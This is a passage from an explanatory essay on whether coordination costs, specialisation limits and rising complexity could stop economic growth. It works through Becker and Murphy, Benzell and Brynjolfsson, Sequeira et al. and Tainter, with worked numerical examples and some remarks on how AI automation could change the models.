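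The cost per firm rises only if each firm needs more partners as the economy grows. In the extreme case where every firm deals with every other, going from 1,000 firms to 2,000 roughly doubles the number of partners each firm has and quadruples the total number of links, from 499,500 to 1,999,000.

Suppose each firm has revenue of $1 million a year and spends $1,000 a year on each partner. A firm with 50 partners then spends 5% of its revenue on them. The table shows how that share changes as the economy adds firms if the number of partners per firm stays at 50, rises by 10% with each doubling of the economy, or rises in proportion to the number of firms.

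| Size of economy | Always 50 partners | 10% more partners per doubling | Partners in proportion to firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 8 | 5% | 6.7% | 40% |
| 16 | 5% | 7.3% | 80% |
| 1,024 | 5% | 13% | More than all revenue |

Firms have ways to keep the number of trading links down. If 1,000 shops each stock goods from the same 100 manufacturers, dealing directly requires 100,000 links. A single wholesaler reduces that to 1,100. The wholesaler charges a fee, and one that grows too large will run into the limits on firm size, but other wholesalers can enter the market.

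### What a limit on the whole economy requires

Growth stops only if the losses from size are large. The automated toy economy described earlier grows until output per unit of capital falls from one to a quarter, when saving is just enough to replace worn-out capital. If links between firms were the only cause of that fall, they would have to cost firms about 76% of revenue. If each firm's number of partners rises in proportion to the number of firms, links reach that cost when the economy is about 15 times its starting size. If the number of partners rises by 10% each time the economy doubles, they reach it at about 400 million times the starting size.

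Both figures depend on the assumptions that technology stands still and that firms keep adding partners even when the extra partners cost more than they are worth. If firms could do just as well with 50 partners, they would stop at 50, and the economy would grow as a collection of loosely connected parts, much like the copied islands.

Size can therefore limit the whole economy only if growth raises a cost for each firm faster than better technology can reduce it. Firms must also be unable to avoid the cost by dealing with fewer partners, either because a shared authority imposes it or because their production depends on those partners. Specialisation could create this dependence, since a firm that makes fewer things for itself has to obtain more from others.

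## Can the cost of coordinating specialists bring growth to a halt?

A surgeon who operates every day gets better at it than a doctor who operates twice a year, but the surgeon's patients need other doctors for everything else. An economy that keeps dividing its work more finely therefore has to devote more resources to coordinating specialists, and those resources might eventually outweigh the gain from specializing.

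In Becker and Murphy's simple model (*The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, 1992), coordination costs limit how finely people divide their work, but whether growth stops depends mainly on how much each addition to knowledge is worth.

### What specialists gain and what they cost

In Becker and Murphy's model, making a product requires many tasks, all of which must be done, and a team of *n* people shares them equally. The team includes everyone who contributes to the product, even people in different firms, so the companies that supply car doors to General Motors belong to the team that makes its cars. The model therefore includes the cost of dealings between firms, a cost that an economy cannot avoid simply by adding more firms.

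People divide their time between learning a task and doing it. In a team of ten, each member has ten times as many hours for each task as someone who works alone, so it pays to learn the task better. General knowledge (*H*) makes the hours spent learning more productive. When people divide their time in the best way, output per person before coordination costs is

$$A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta}$$

*A* stands for technology. Output per person rises by gamma (γ) percent with 1% more knowledge and by theta (θ) percent with a 1% larger team. If θ is 0.5, people spend a third of their time learning, and doubling the team raises output per person by 41%.

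If nothing offset this gain, the best team would include everyone. But members of a large team each receive a small share of what it produces, so they have more reason to shirk. Specialists whose work is indispensable can hold out for more money. There are also more chances for a supplier to fail or for someone to pass on misleading information. Becker and Murphy represent all these problems by a cost per person that rises with the size of the team. Output per person after paying it (*y*) is

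$$y = A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta} - \lambda n^{\beta}$$

Lambda (λ) sets the general level of coordination costs, and beta (β) determines how steeply they rise as the team grows. A best team size exists only if β is greater than θ.

Suppose θ is 0.5, β is 1.5, λ is 1 and *AH*<sup>γ</sup> is 30. The table shows rounded figures for output per person in teams of different sizes.

| Team size | Before coordination costs | Coordination costs | After coordination costs |
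|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 1.0 | 29.0 |
| 5 | 67.1 | 11.2 | 55.9 |
| 10 | 94.9 | 31.6 | 63.2 |
| 20 | 134.2 | 89.4 | 44.7 |
| 30 | 164.3 | 164.3 | 0.0 |

The best team has ten members. To find this without trying every size, set the gain from slightly enlarging the team equal to the extra coordination cost:

$$\theta A H^{\gamma} n^{\theta-1} = \beta \lambda n^{\beta-1}$$

Solving for *n* gives

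$$n^* = \left(\frac{\theta A H^{\gamma}}{\beta \lambda}\right)^{1/(\beta-\theta)}$$

With the numbers above, the bracket is 0.5 × 30 / 1.5, or 10, and the exponent is 1.

Becker and Murphy disagree with Adam Smith, who thought that the size of the market was the main limit on specialisation. They point out that a large city has many psychiatrists with much the same skills, who could divide the field more narrowly if market size were the only limit. Paediatricians rarely specialise in a single disease because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several specialists. Smith's example was a pin factory, and Becker and Murphy ask why England's pin factories did not merge and divide the work further. They concede that the factories may have made pins of different quality or served separate local markets, so the medical examples seem more convincing.

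### How knowledge enlarges the best team

If better knowledge or technology doubles *AH*<sup>γ</sup> to 60, the best team size also doubles, to 20 people, and output per person rises 2.83-fold, from 63.2 to 178.9. Output per person would have doubled even with the same team size and the same fraction of output lost to coordination. The rest of the increase comes from finer specialisation, which becomes worthwhile because each specialist now produces more.

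Putting the best team size back into the formula for output removes *n* altogether:

$$y^* = k\,(A H^{\gamma})^{\beta/(\beta-\theta)}$$

Here *k* is a constant that depends on θ, β and λ. In the example, *k* is 0.385 and the exponent is 1.5.

The formula also implies that the best team always spends the same share of its gross output on coordination, θ/β, which is a third in the example. The team of ten spends 31.6 out of 94.9 per person. The later team of twenty spends 89.4 out of 268.3, which is almost three times as much but still a third of output. So an economy with ever more managers, lawyers and brokers isn't necessarily approaching a limit, even if its spending on coordination grows enormously.

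### When growth fades, holds steady or accelerates

To turn this into a model of growth, Becker and Murphy assume that people build next year's knowledge out of whatever they do not consume this year. Investing in knowledge raises output, which pays for more knowledge. The strength of this loop depends on the exponent on *H* once team size has adjusted:

$$\frac{\beta\gamma}{\beta-\theta}$$

If the exponent is below 1, meaning βγ is less than β − θ, each extra 1% of knowledge adds less than 1% to output, and the return on further investment falls until growth stops. If βγ equals β − θ, the return stays constant and growth can continue at a steady rate. If βγ is greater, the return rises as knowledge accumulates, and growth accelerates.

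With θ at 0.5 and β at 1.5, the threshold for γ is two thirds. The table shows three economies with different values of γ. Each starts with output per person of 100 and a best team size of ten, invests a constant share of its output, and grows by 20% in the first period. Technology and the coordination parameters stay fixed. The numbers in brackets are the best team sizes.

| Period | γ = 0.6 | γ = 2/3 | γ = 0.75 |
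|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 (10) | 100 (10) | 100 (10) |
| 1 | 120 (11) | 120 (11) | 120 (11) |
| 5 | 211 (16) | 249 (18) | 322 (22) |
| 10 | 328 (22) | 619 (34) | 2,652 (89) |
| 15 | 425 (26) | 1,541 (62) | 118,400 (1,119) |
| Eventually | 619 (34) | Steady 20% growth | Ever faster growth |

Every economy in the table, including the one that takes off, has a best team size in every period, so a best size does not imply a plateau. Growth depends on whether the best size keeps rising and how much extra output the larger teams bring.

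Even in the economy that levels off, the main cause is that γ is below 1, not coordination costs. Becker and Murphy expect γ to be below 1 because human capacity is limited, so it gets harder to add to what a person knows. Specialisation partly compensates, since each person can learn a smaller part of what there is to know, but coordination costs limit how much it can help. Without specialisation, the exponent on *H* would be γ, and growth would fade even in the economy where γ is 0.75. But if γ were 1, people working alone would earn a constant return on new knowledge, and growth could continue without larger teams.

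Growth also fades to zero only if technology stops improving. If *A* improves by 1% per period in the economy where γ is 0.6, output eventually grows by about 16% per period. The growth rate plateaus, but output keeps rising. Growth is this fast because 0.6 is close to the dividing line. If γ were 0.3, the same improvement would give growth of only about 2.8%.

The middle column is less realistic than it looks, because its steady growth requires βγ to equal β − θ exactly, and the model gives no reason why it should. A γ below the dividing line, combined with steadily improving technology, explains steady growth more robustly.

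Growth in the takeoff column also has a limit if people do all the work. The best team grows until it includes the whole population, and more knowledge can't enlarge it further. Growth would then fade because γ is below 1. But with eight billion people, output per person in the example would first rise more than twenty-trillion-fold. An economy that could build more workers would not face this limit.

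### Does coordination use up goods or time?

The formula favours growth by assuming that the cost of coordination doesn't depend on how much people know. For a ten-person team, the cost is 31.6 units per person whether its members know very little or a great deal. This is reasonable for freight charges or the price of a telephone line, but meetings take time, which is worth more when people can produce more in an hour.

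Suppose coordination costs rise in proportion to *AH*<sup>γ</sup>, so that large teams lose a fraction of their potential output instead of a fixed amount:

$$y = A H^{\gamma}\left(n^{\theta} - \frac{n^{\beta}}{30}\right)$$

With *AH*<sup>γ</sup> at 30, this gives the same output as the earlier formula for every team size. But when *AH*<sup>γ</sup> doubles, the best team still has ten members, and output per person only doubles, to 126.5. The dividing line for γ moves from two thirds to 1, so the economy with a γ of 0.75, which took off in the table, would now level off.

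*Organizing Intelligence* uses a formula of this kind for the firm, so the best firm size increases with better coordination but not with more competent workers. In Becker and Murphy's model, by contrast, more knowledge alone increases the best team size.

History appears to fit Becker and Murphy's version better. They report that probably no more than 15% of doctors were specialists in the nineteenth century, compared with over 75% of American doctors in recent years. Sixteenth-century European cities had perhaps a few hundred occupations, while the telephone directory of a small American city lists thousands of specialised services. But the cost of coordination also fell greatly over those centuries, which would have encouraged specialisation under either formula. Becker and Murphy credit both the growth of knowledge and cheaper coordination, and their examples do not separate the two effects.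 Coordination takes both equipment and time, so the truth probably lies between the two formulas.

### Running out of ways to specialise

Becker and Murphy assume that people can go on dividing tasks forever. Yang and Borland (1991), in *A Microeconomic Mechanism for Economic Growth*, also explain growth by the division of labour, but in their model the gains from further division eventually run out.

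*Specialization and Division of Labor* (Yang and Ng, 1998) describes how specialisation develops. At first, people are not productive enough to afford the costs of trading, so they make everything for themselves. As they slowly gain experience, they can afford to trade a little and so specialise a little. Specialising speeds up their learning, and the extra output pays for more trade. In an example with four people and four goods, everyone first makes all four. Later, each person sells one good and buys one but still makes three. In the end, each makes only one good and buys the other three, so nobody can specialise any further.

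The growth rate falls while people are self-sufficient, rises as they divide the work, and falls again once specialisation is complete. Trading costs take a growing share of income as the division of labour develops, but growth eventually slows because the gains from specialising run out, not because trading has become too expensive. Growth stays positive throughout. Whether output has a ceiling depends on how quickly the growth rate falls. If output rose by the same amount every year, for example, its growth rate would keep falling but output would never reach a ceiling.

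This gives a reason to expect an acceleration to end, but it depends on the assumption that the number of useful specialities is limited. Yang and Ng also describe models in which the number of goods increases as trading gets cheaper, and the telephone directory suggests that new specialities have been appearing for centuries. An economy could presumably exhaust the specialities available with today's products long before it ran out of new products to make.

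### When better communication slows growth

*Organizing Growth* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2007) finds that cheaper coordination can slow growth as well as help it, because cheaper communication encourages people to improve how they use an existing technology instead of developing a new one.

They start from Garicano's model of the firm, in which workers handle common problems and pass harder ones to experts. The experts may work in the same firm or sell their services as consultants. People train as experts only after seeing which valuable problems others have left unsolved, so the economy can add only one layer of experts in each period.

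An invented example shows how the gains from extra layers of experts shrink. Suppose solving a problem yields 1 unit of output. A worker takes a full period to produce a problem, and an expert needs half a period to hear about it. Learning to solve half of all problems uses up 0.31 units of output, and each further halving of the unsolved share uses up the same amount. People who work alone learn to solve 55% of their problems and have 0.19 units left after learning. One layer of experts raises this to 0.33 and a second raises it to 0.37, but no number of layers can raise it above 0.38.

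Better organisation alone thus leads to a plateau in output. To keep growing, the economy has to switch to better technologies, and each switch makes the old expertise useless, so the layers have to form again. People invest in the next technology while they are still using the current one, and they switch once the gains from adding more layers are small enough. In one simulation by Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, a switch happens every 21 periods, and output falls for at least one period afterwards.

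Easier communication lets each expert handle more problems. That makes future technologies more valuable, but it also makes it worthwhile to add more layers to the current technology, which delays the switch. The delay matters a great deal if people are impatient. In the same simulation, people value output in the next period at 87% of output now, so they value a gain ten periods away at 25% of its size and one twenty periods away at 6%. If the gain is distant enough, they stop investing in new technology, and output approaches the limit of the old one. A similar problem arises when inventors can keep only a small part of what their inventions are worth to later generations.

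In the simulations, growth stops only when communication costs are intermediate. When they are very high, people build few layers of experts and soon look for a better technology. When they are very low, people also soon look for a better technology, because the first few layers provide most of the benefit. Lowering the cost of acquiring knowledge always raises growth, because people who know more themselves have less need for a long chain of experts.

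Some evidence supports the assumption that new technologies need new organisations. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg cite Rebecca Henderson's study of companies that made photolithographic equipment, which is used to make computer chips. Perkin-Elmer had 78% of sales in one generation of the technology and less than 1% two generations later, when Nikon had 70%. This shows how badly an organisation built around one technology can do with the next. But it hardly tests the prediction that better communication can stop growth, and if anything, the industry kept moving to new technologies.

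The prediction also depends on the assumption that better communication does not make new layers form faster. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg acknowledge that if it did, cheaper communication would raise growth in a wider range of cases. AI systems that could quickly learn to solve new kinds of problem would probably also help layers form sooner. This kind of stagnation therefore seems a greater danger in an economy where organisations change slowly than in a fully automated one.

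### What automation could change

In Becker and Murphy's model, automation would matter most if it raised γ. They set γ below 1 because a human mind has limited capacity, but engineers can give a machine more memory or copy what it has learned. If γ were 1 and the other numbers were unchanged, the exponent on *H* would be 1.5 and growth would accelerate at any level of coordination costs. If coordination instead took a fixed fraction of potential output, a γ of 1 would give steady growth, and only a higher value would produce a takeoff.

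Removing the human limit would not guarantee a γ of 1, however. Even if a machine could absorb any amount of knowledge, each addition might be less useful than the last. In the model, knowledge is also easy to obtain, because people can turn unconsumed output directly into more of it.

Automation could also lower λ, for example if software agents negotiated contracts or checked deliveries. *The Headless Firm* (2026) argues that AI, like the telephone in Coase's account, reduces both the cost of coordinating within firms and the cost of using markets. Becker and Murphy's teams span multiple firms, so both changes reduce λ.

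Halving λ in the example doubles the best team size and immediately raises output per person by 41%. When γ is 0.6, the extra output then supports more knowledge, which makes even larger teams worthwhile, and the eventual plateau is 32 times as high. It would be only about 2.4 times as high if γ were 0.4. Growth still stops in both cases, because λ does not appear in the condition that separates a plateau from a takeoff. λ would have to keep falling for output to keep growing.

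The cost of coordinating specialists may be unable to halt growth. In *AI as Coordination-Compressing Capital* (Farach, 2026), a manager spends some time on each worker, and AI reduces the routine part of that time. Another part may remain, for consequential decisions that no one can easily test in advance, such as whether a newspaper should run a contested story. If each worker takes up a tenth of a manager's time, the manager can supervise ten people. If AI can reduce this to a fiftieth but no further, the limit rises to fifty and stays there. If AI can reduce it towards zero, the limit disappears. Farach assumes the minimum time per worker instead of measuring it. A firm could also hire more managers, so the minimum limits each manager's team more directly than it limits the economy.

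How steeply coordination costs rise with team size matters more than their level. In the economy where γ is 0.6, reducing β from 1.5 to anything below 1.25 turns the plateau into a takeoff. *Organizing Intelligence* shows how sensitive the best firm size can be to a parameter of this kind. In its example, the best size is 6 workers when the coordination score is 0.75, about 16 when it is 0.9, and 174 when it is 0.99. At 1 or above, there is no best size. Today's AI agents coordinate poorly, but measuring how their coordination costs change as teams get larger would help more in predicting future growth than measuring the average cost.

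Automation might also make specialisation less important. People specialise partly because each person has to learn skills separately and has limited time to do so. If one AI system learns a task, its developers can copy the skill to a million others. That would lower θ, the gain from working in larger teams. If θ fell close to zero, workers would have little reason to depend on one another, so coordination would cost little. Specialisation would then no longer make up for diminishing returns to knowledge, so without technological progress, growth could continue only if γ were at least 1.

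## Does rising complexity slow growth?

As an economy divides its work more finely, its products can become harder to make and its teams harder to coordinate. Jones (2022) notes in *Recipes and Economic Growth* that a state-of-the-art machine for printing computer chips weighs 180 tons and combines inputs from 5,000 suppliers. If products keep getting more complex as an economy grows, the difficulty of making them work might eventually cancel out the benefit of better designs.

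### More ideas than anyone can use

This worry came partly from an optimistic theory. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) treated new ideas as combinations of old ones, like the new varieties plant breeders get by crossing existing plants. Each successful idea can be combined with all the others, so the supply of possible ideas grows faster and faster.

Matt Clancy's explainer *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which researchers start with 100 ideas, test every pair and find that 1% of the pairs are useful. The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas, for a total of 149. Repeatedly testing all the new pairs raises the total to 209, 316, 596, 1,871 and then 17,591, which leaves 153 million pairs untested. At $1 million per test, testing them all would cost more than seven times US GDP in 2020.

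From then on, there are more ideas than anyone can afford to try, and progress depends on how much the economy can spend on developing them. Weitzman concluded that this development, not the supply of ideas, is the ultimate limit to growth. If the cost of each success stays constant, growth settles at a steady rate. If combinations of ideas become easier to develop, output can become infinite in finite time. If they become harder to develop and growth depends heavily on new ideas, growth can stop even with plenty of ideas left to try.

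Jones drops the assumption that all useful ideas are equally good. He recounts that the economist George Akerlof once asked whether most combinations were like chicken ice cream. In Jones's model, only the best recipe matters, and excellent recipes are so rare that researchers have to square the number they try to double the quality of the best one. But doubling the number of ingredients also squares the number of possible recipes. Ten ingredients, each either included or left out, make about a thousand recipes, 20 make about a million, and 40 make about a trillion. Doubling the number of ingredients therefore roughly doubles the quality of the best recipe, and productivity grows as fast as the number of ingredients that researchers have explored.

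Clancy points out that this works only if researchers can recognise promising combinations without testing every one. Otherwise, testing can't keep up with the number of combinations, and progress slows. In *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2019) assume that the ability to search weakens as the possibilities multiply, so progress in their model slows but never stops. AI could search far more combinations than people can, but just 266 ideas can be combined in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe. Human inventors have made progress while searching only a tiny fraction of the possibilities, so AI may not need to search them all either.

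### As good as the worst part

Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2021), in *The Innovation-Complexity Trade-off*, accept that ideas are abundant but argue that complex ones are hard to carry out. In their model, a product has *M* points of failure, such as the steps in a production process or the parts of a Swiss watch. A firm's success at each point is a random number between 0 and 1, and the lowest of these numbers determines how good the whole product is. The firm's productivity (*A*) is that lowest number multiplied by the product's peak quality (*P*), which a firm would reach if it did everything perfectly:

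$$A = P \times \min(X_1, \ldots, X_M)$$

With one point of failure, the average firm achieves half the peak quality. With ten, it achieves an eleventh, and with twenty, less than 5%.

Each firm pays a fixed cost (*F*) to enter the market, finds out how productive it is, and then rents capital (*K*) at an interest rate *r*. Its profit is

$$A\sqrt{K} - rK - F$$

Profit is highest when the firm rents *A*²/4*r*² units of capital. It then has revenue of *A*²/2*r* and pays rent of *A*²/4*r*, which leaves *A*²/4*r* to cover the fixed cost. New firms keep entering and bidding up the interest rate until the average firm makes no profit. The average value of *A*² is 2*P*²/((*M*+1)(*M*+2)), so the interest rate settles at

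$$r = \frac{P^2}{2F(M+1)(M+2)}$$

At this step, the 2021 draft mistakenly subtracts the amount of capital, *A*²/4*r*², instead of the cost of renting it. The resulting formula is more complicated and never gives an interest rate below 100% per period. The conclusion still holds, because the interest rate rises with *P* and falls with *M* in both versions.

People in the model save a constant share of output and capital never wears out, so the growth rate is the saving rate multiplied by the interest rate, *r*. Suppose people save 20% of output and the interest rate is 10% when products have ten points of failure. Growth is then 2%. The table shows how growth changes with the number of points of failure, first with peak quality unchanged and then with peak quality rising in proportion.

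| Points of failure | Growth with the same peak quality | Growth with peak quality in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.3% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 20 | 0.57% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 0.15% | 2.5% |
| 80 | 0.04% | 2.5% |

Doubling a product's points of failure from 10 to 20 without improving peak quality cuts the interest rate, and with it growth, by about 71%. Peak quality would have to rise by 87% to offset this. Once products have many points of failure, extra complexity speeds up growth only if it raises peak quality by a larger percentage than it raises the number of points of failure.

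The economy can still expand by adding firms, so size itself would slow growth only if larger economies had to make more complex products.

It isn't obvious why firms would have to adopt more complex designs. The model gives every firm the same level of complexity and doesn't let any of them keep an older, simpler design. In an earlier set of slides, *The Innovation/Complexity Trade-off*, Benzell and Brynjolfsson (2020) acknowledge that a watchmaker could stop adding features and replicate what works, while the economy grows by accumulating capital. They suggest that the watchmaker might have to accept more complexity once the simpler ideas run out. But a simple watch still works after watchmakers run out of simple improvements, so complexity could make growth slower than it was only if customers or regulators rejected the old design.

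The model's main evidence comes from the sizes of firms. More points of failure make perfection rarer, so the few firms that come close to it are larger relative to the average. In the model, the largest possible firm is 66 times the average size with 10 points of failure and 231 times with 20. Benzell and Brynjolfsson found that the distribution of US firms' payrolls had become more skewed in three of the four sectors they examined. Skewness increased most in retail and did not increase in manufacturing. This pattern fits poorly with a theory about watches and chip factories, and large retail chains may have grown for different reasons.

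### Putting the parts into modules

The number of points of failure depends on a product's design as well as its number of parts. If a watchmaker has to calibrate each part and align it with every other part, a watch with 1,000 parts has 1,000 calibrations and 499,500 alignments, or 500,500 points of failure.

Alternatively, the watchmaker can group the parts into modules. Parts then have to fit the other parts in the same module, and each module has to fit the other modules. If μ is the number of equal modules, the number of points of failure is

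$$M = N + \frac{N(N/\mu - 1)}{2} + \frac{\mu(\mu - 1)}{2}$$

The 2021 draft also describes μ at one point as the size of each module, but the formula works only if μ is the number of modules. With 100 modules of 10 parts, the watch has 1,000 calibrations, 4,500 alignments within modules and 4,950 between them. The total is 10,450, about 98% fewer than before and the lowest possible with equal modules.

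The formula for the interest rate implies that, at the same peak quality, this redesign would make capital about 2,300 times as profitable. That is hard to believe even of a very good redesign. It suggests that the model exaggerates the damage from each additional point of failure, probably because its firms can't find and fix their worst part.

The points of failure in a watch with *N* parts increase in proportion to *N*² without modules, but only *N*<sup>4/3</sup> with the best modular design. Suppose peak quality rises in proportion to *N*<sup>1.5</sup>, so that doubling the number of parts makes a perfect watch 2.8 times as good. Without modules, each doubling would eventually halve the growth rate, whereas with modules it would raise the rate by 26%. The same inventions can therefore slow growth or accelerate it, depending on how well people organise the parts.

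Modules can also contain smaller modules. In the slides, Benzell and Brynjolfsson quote a parable by Herbert Simon about two watchmakers whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. The other, Hora, builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. Under the counting rule above, Hora's design has 5,995 points of failure. If he added another level each time the number of parts grew tenfold, there would always be fewer than six points of failure per part. Peak quality would then have to rise only slightly faster than the number of parts for growth to keep speeding up.

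This result depends on the assumption that fitting two modules together is a single task, however much they contain. Heat, vibration and weight from one module often affect others, and a designer may not discover this until the whole product is running. A firm can avoid some of the fitting work by buying standard components, which its suppliers have already calibrated. Benzell and Brynjolfsson call this commodification and suggest that in the extreme case, where a firm has no difficult steps left to master, any rate of technological progress would accelerate growth.

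Progress can also make a product simpler. Benzell and Brynjolfsson compare a modern patented propeller engine, which has 196 labelled parts and produces 600 horsepower, with Frank Whittle's 1940 jet engine, which had about 50 labelled parts and produced 2,187 horsepower. The jet engine was heavier but delivered about two and a half times as much power per pound. The part counts are rough, because inventors label only the parts they need to explain in a patent drawing, but the example is still a reason to doubt that complexity must rise with every improvement.

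### Does a larger workforce slow research?

Sequeira, Gil and Afonso (2018), in *Endogenous Growth and Entropy*, apply complexity to research instead of production. In their model, a larger workforce can supply more researchers, but it also creates a larger market, in which a new product costs more to develop and launch. Firms need more prototypes, assembly lines and training, for example. Knowledge (*A*) is the number of technologies in use, and it grows at the rate

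$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = \delta\,\frac{L_A}{L^{\chi}}$$

*L*<sub>A</sub> is the number of researchers, *L* is the whole workforce, and delta (δ) is the productivity of research. Chi (χ) is the complexity index, which determines how much a larger workforce hinders growth. If a constant share of workers do research, doubling the workforce doubles the growth rate when χ is 0 and raises it by 41% when χ is 0.5. Doubling the workforce has no effect on the growth rate when χ is 1 and lowers it by 29% when χ is 1.5.

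The index rises as technologies accumulate. Sequeira and colleagues borrow its formula from entropy, a measure of how disordered or diverse a system is:

$$\chi(A) = b\,\frac{1 - A^{1-q}}{q-1}$$

The parameter *b* scales the index, and *q* determines how quickly it levels off. If *b* is 1 and *q* is 2, the index is 0.5 with 2 technologies, 0.9 with 10 and 0.99 with 100, and it never exceeds 1. For any *q* above 1, the index approaches a long-run value of *b*/(*q* − 1). The economy's future in the model depends on that value:

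| Long-run index | Effect of a larger workforce | Growth if the population keeps rising |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Speeds up growth | Keeps accelerating |
| Exactly 1 | None | Steady |
| Above 1 | Slows growth | Eventually stops |
| No limit (*q* is 1 or less) | Slows growth more and more | Eventually stops |

In the last case, growth would stop even with a constant population, because new technologies alone would keep increasing complexity.

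Sequeira and colleagues estimated *b* and *q* from US data on knowledge, researchers and the workforce, extrapolating some of the series back to 1870. They measured knowledge in two ways, by total factor productivity and by the stock of patents, and fitted the formula to three periods. Dividing their estimates of *b* by *q* − 1 gives the long-run index for each fit. The last column assumes that a constant share of workers do research.

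| Measure and period | *b* | *q* | Long-run index | Effect of doubling the workforce on knowledge growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity, 1870–2000 | 2.08 | 3.19 | 0.95 | About +3.5% |
| Productivity, 1900–2000 | 1.58 | 2.66 | 0.95 | About +3.5% |
| Productivity, 1950–2000 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 1.00 | None |
| Patents, 1870–2000 | 0.23 | 1.17 | 1.35 | −22% |
| Patents, 1900–2000 | 0.24 | 1.18 | 1.33 | −21% |
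| Patents, 1950–2000 | 0.36 | 1.36 | 1.00 | None |

The estimated effect of a larger workforce thus depends on the measure of knowledge and the period. It is slightly positive in the long productivity series and strongly negative in the long patent series, but neither measure shows an effect when the data start in 1950.

The estimates are also imprecise. In the productivity fit that starts in 1870, the standard error of *q* is 0.54, and lowering *q* from 3.19 to 3.0 while holding *b* fixed would raise the long-run index from 0.95 to 1.04. Sequeira and colleagues advise caution about their confidence intervals because they had few observations and such estimates are unreliable when the data trend over time.

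A more basic problem is that they did not measure complexity directly. They calculated χ as whatever value reconciled the number of researchers with the growth of knowledge. Anything else that made research less productive, such as running out of easy discoveries, could therefore show up as complexity.

Something had to offset the growing number of researchers, because with χ set to 0 throughout, Sequeira and colleagues' model gave productivity growth of 3.69% a year in 2000, compared with about 1% in the data. With χ set to 1 throughout, productivity growth stayed constant from 1860 to 2000, so the model missed the acceleration after the Industrial Revolution. A rising index fits the data better than either constant value, but the better fit doesn't show what caused the offset.

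Simulations that fit past growth well can still project different futures. Sequeira and colleagues extended theirs forward, assuming that population growth slowly falls to zero. They considered two simulations the best matches to history. In the one that uses patent estimates starting in 1870, knowledge stops growing around 2450 and output per person around 2500. In the one that uses patent estimates starting in 1950, growth slows for about two centuries and then holds steady. They also tried a *q* of 0.99. None of their estimates supported that value, but it reproduced the growth of output per person very well, especially after the 1960s. In that simulation, productivity growth ends around 2120.

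The uncertainty would matter much sooner if machine workers added to the workforce as people do, a case the model does not include. If the share of workers in research stayed constant, a workforce 1,000 times as large would raise the growth rate of knowledge by about 41% with an index of 0.95, but lower it by about 91% with an index of 1.35.

Evidence from several countries is slightly more encouraging. In *Complexity and Growth*, Bucci, Carbonari and colleagues (2020) studied 18 rich countries between 1983 and 2007. In their model, each new kind of input lets producers specialise but makes the final product harder to assemble. They used a statistical model to sort each country's years into four groups, with average growth in income per person ranging from 1.1% to 6.6% a year. They estimated that, after subtracting the losses from complexity, income grew 0.07 percentage points faster in the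 slowest group and 0.50 points faster in the fastest when the variety of inputs grew one point faster.

The gains were therefore larger than the losses in every group. The differences between groups are less informative, because the calculation omits a constant term that would capture growth from other causes. Some of that growth is probably counted as a benefit of new inputs, so the estimated benefit would be higher in fast-growing countries even if complexity harmed all the groups equally.

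### The rising cost of solving problems

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter extended the argument to whole societies. *Social complexity and sustainability* (Tainter, 2006) uses "complexity" to mean such things as specialised roles, layers of hierarchy and rules of behaviour. Societies add these to solve problems, and they first try the solutions that work well and need few resources. Later solutions need more resources and achieve less, and eventually an addition may use more than it is worth. A long period of falling returns can leave a society stagnant or vulnerable to collapse.

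One of Tainter's examples is American dairy farming between 1850 and 1910. Farmers extended milking into the winter, fed their cows better and improved sanitation. The annual yield per cow rose by 50%, but output per unit of labour fell by 17.5%. In another example, from northern Greece, farm labour was about 15 times as productive at 200 hours per hectare as at 2,000. This must refer to the last hours worked. If it were an average, the farmer working 2,000 hours would have had the smaller harvest, but Tainter writes that it was larger. The example is also weak evidence about complexity, since adding hours to a fixed plot brings diminishing returns even if the work stays simple.

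Tainter's index of American health care from 1930 to 1982 is also questionable. It divides life expectancy by the percentage of national income spent on health. Suppose spending doubled from 4% to 8% of income while life expectancy rose from 60 to 75 years. The index would fall from 15 to about 9, even though people were living 15 years longer. Since life expectancy cannot keep doubling, almost any large increase in spending's share of income would look like a decline in productivity.

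The historical cases are hard to interpret too. *Sudden losses of complexity*, a London Review of Books review of Tainter's 1988 book, lists collapses including those of the Hittite Empire, the Minoan civilisation and the Western Roman Empire. But a list of collapses cannot show how often equally complex societies survived. Even the Roman case is less secure than it once seemed. History & Policy (2006) reports that the old picture of economic collapse in the late empire rested on limited evidence.

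Tainter does not treat collapse as inevitable. Some societies have survived by simplifying, and others have become still more complex by using more energy. In *Complexity, problem solving, and sustainable societies*, Tainter (1996) argued that problem-solving systems eventually need growing supplies of energy to avoid collapse. On that view, complexity increases the energy that growth requires, and growth can continue only if the energy supply keeps up.

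*Resilience through simplification*, an essay on Resilience, accepts that solving problems usually makes a society more complex, but argues that past some point complexity becomes a problem itself and people should simplify voluntarily. The effect on growth would depend on how they did it. Giving up goods and services would lower output, but replacing a complicated design with a simpler one that works better, as happened with jet engines, would leave room for more growth.

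## How strong would the losses from size have to be to prevent a takeoff?

Coordination costs and complicated products both reduce what an economy gains by expanding. But a larger economy can pay for more research, which makes all its inputs more productive. Losses from size prevent a takeoff only if they outweigh that gain, so how strong they must be depends on how much extra research it takes to improve technology.

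### Why steady growth takes more and more research

Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, explains growth with a simple model that economists call semi-endogenous. It starts from the fact that any number of people can use an idea at once. Giving a million workers a computer each takes a million computers, but programmers have to write a spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, and a larger population has more researchers to find them. Productivity grows at the rate

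$$\frac{\Delta A}{A} = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\varphi}}$$

Here *A* is productivity, *R* is research effort and *c* is a constant. Lambda (λ) is below 1 if extra researchers partly duplicate each other's work. Phi (φ) measures how much harder improvements become as productivity rises.

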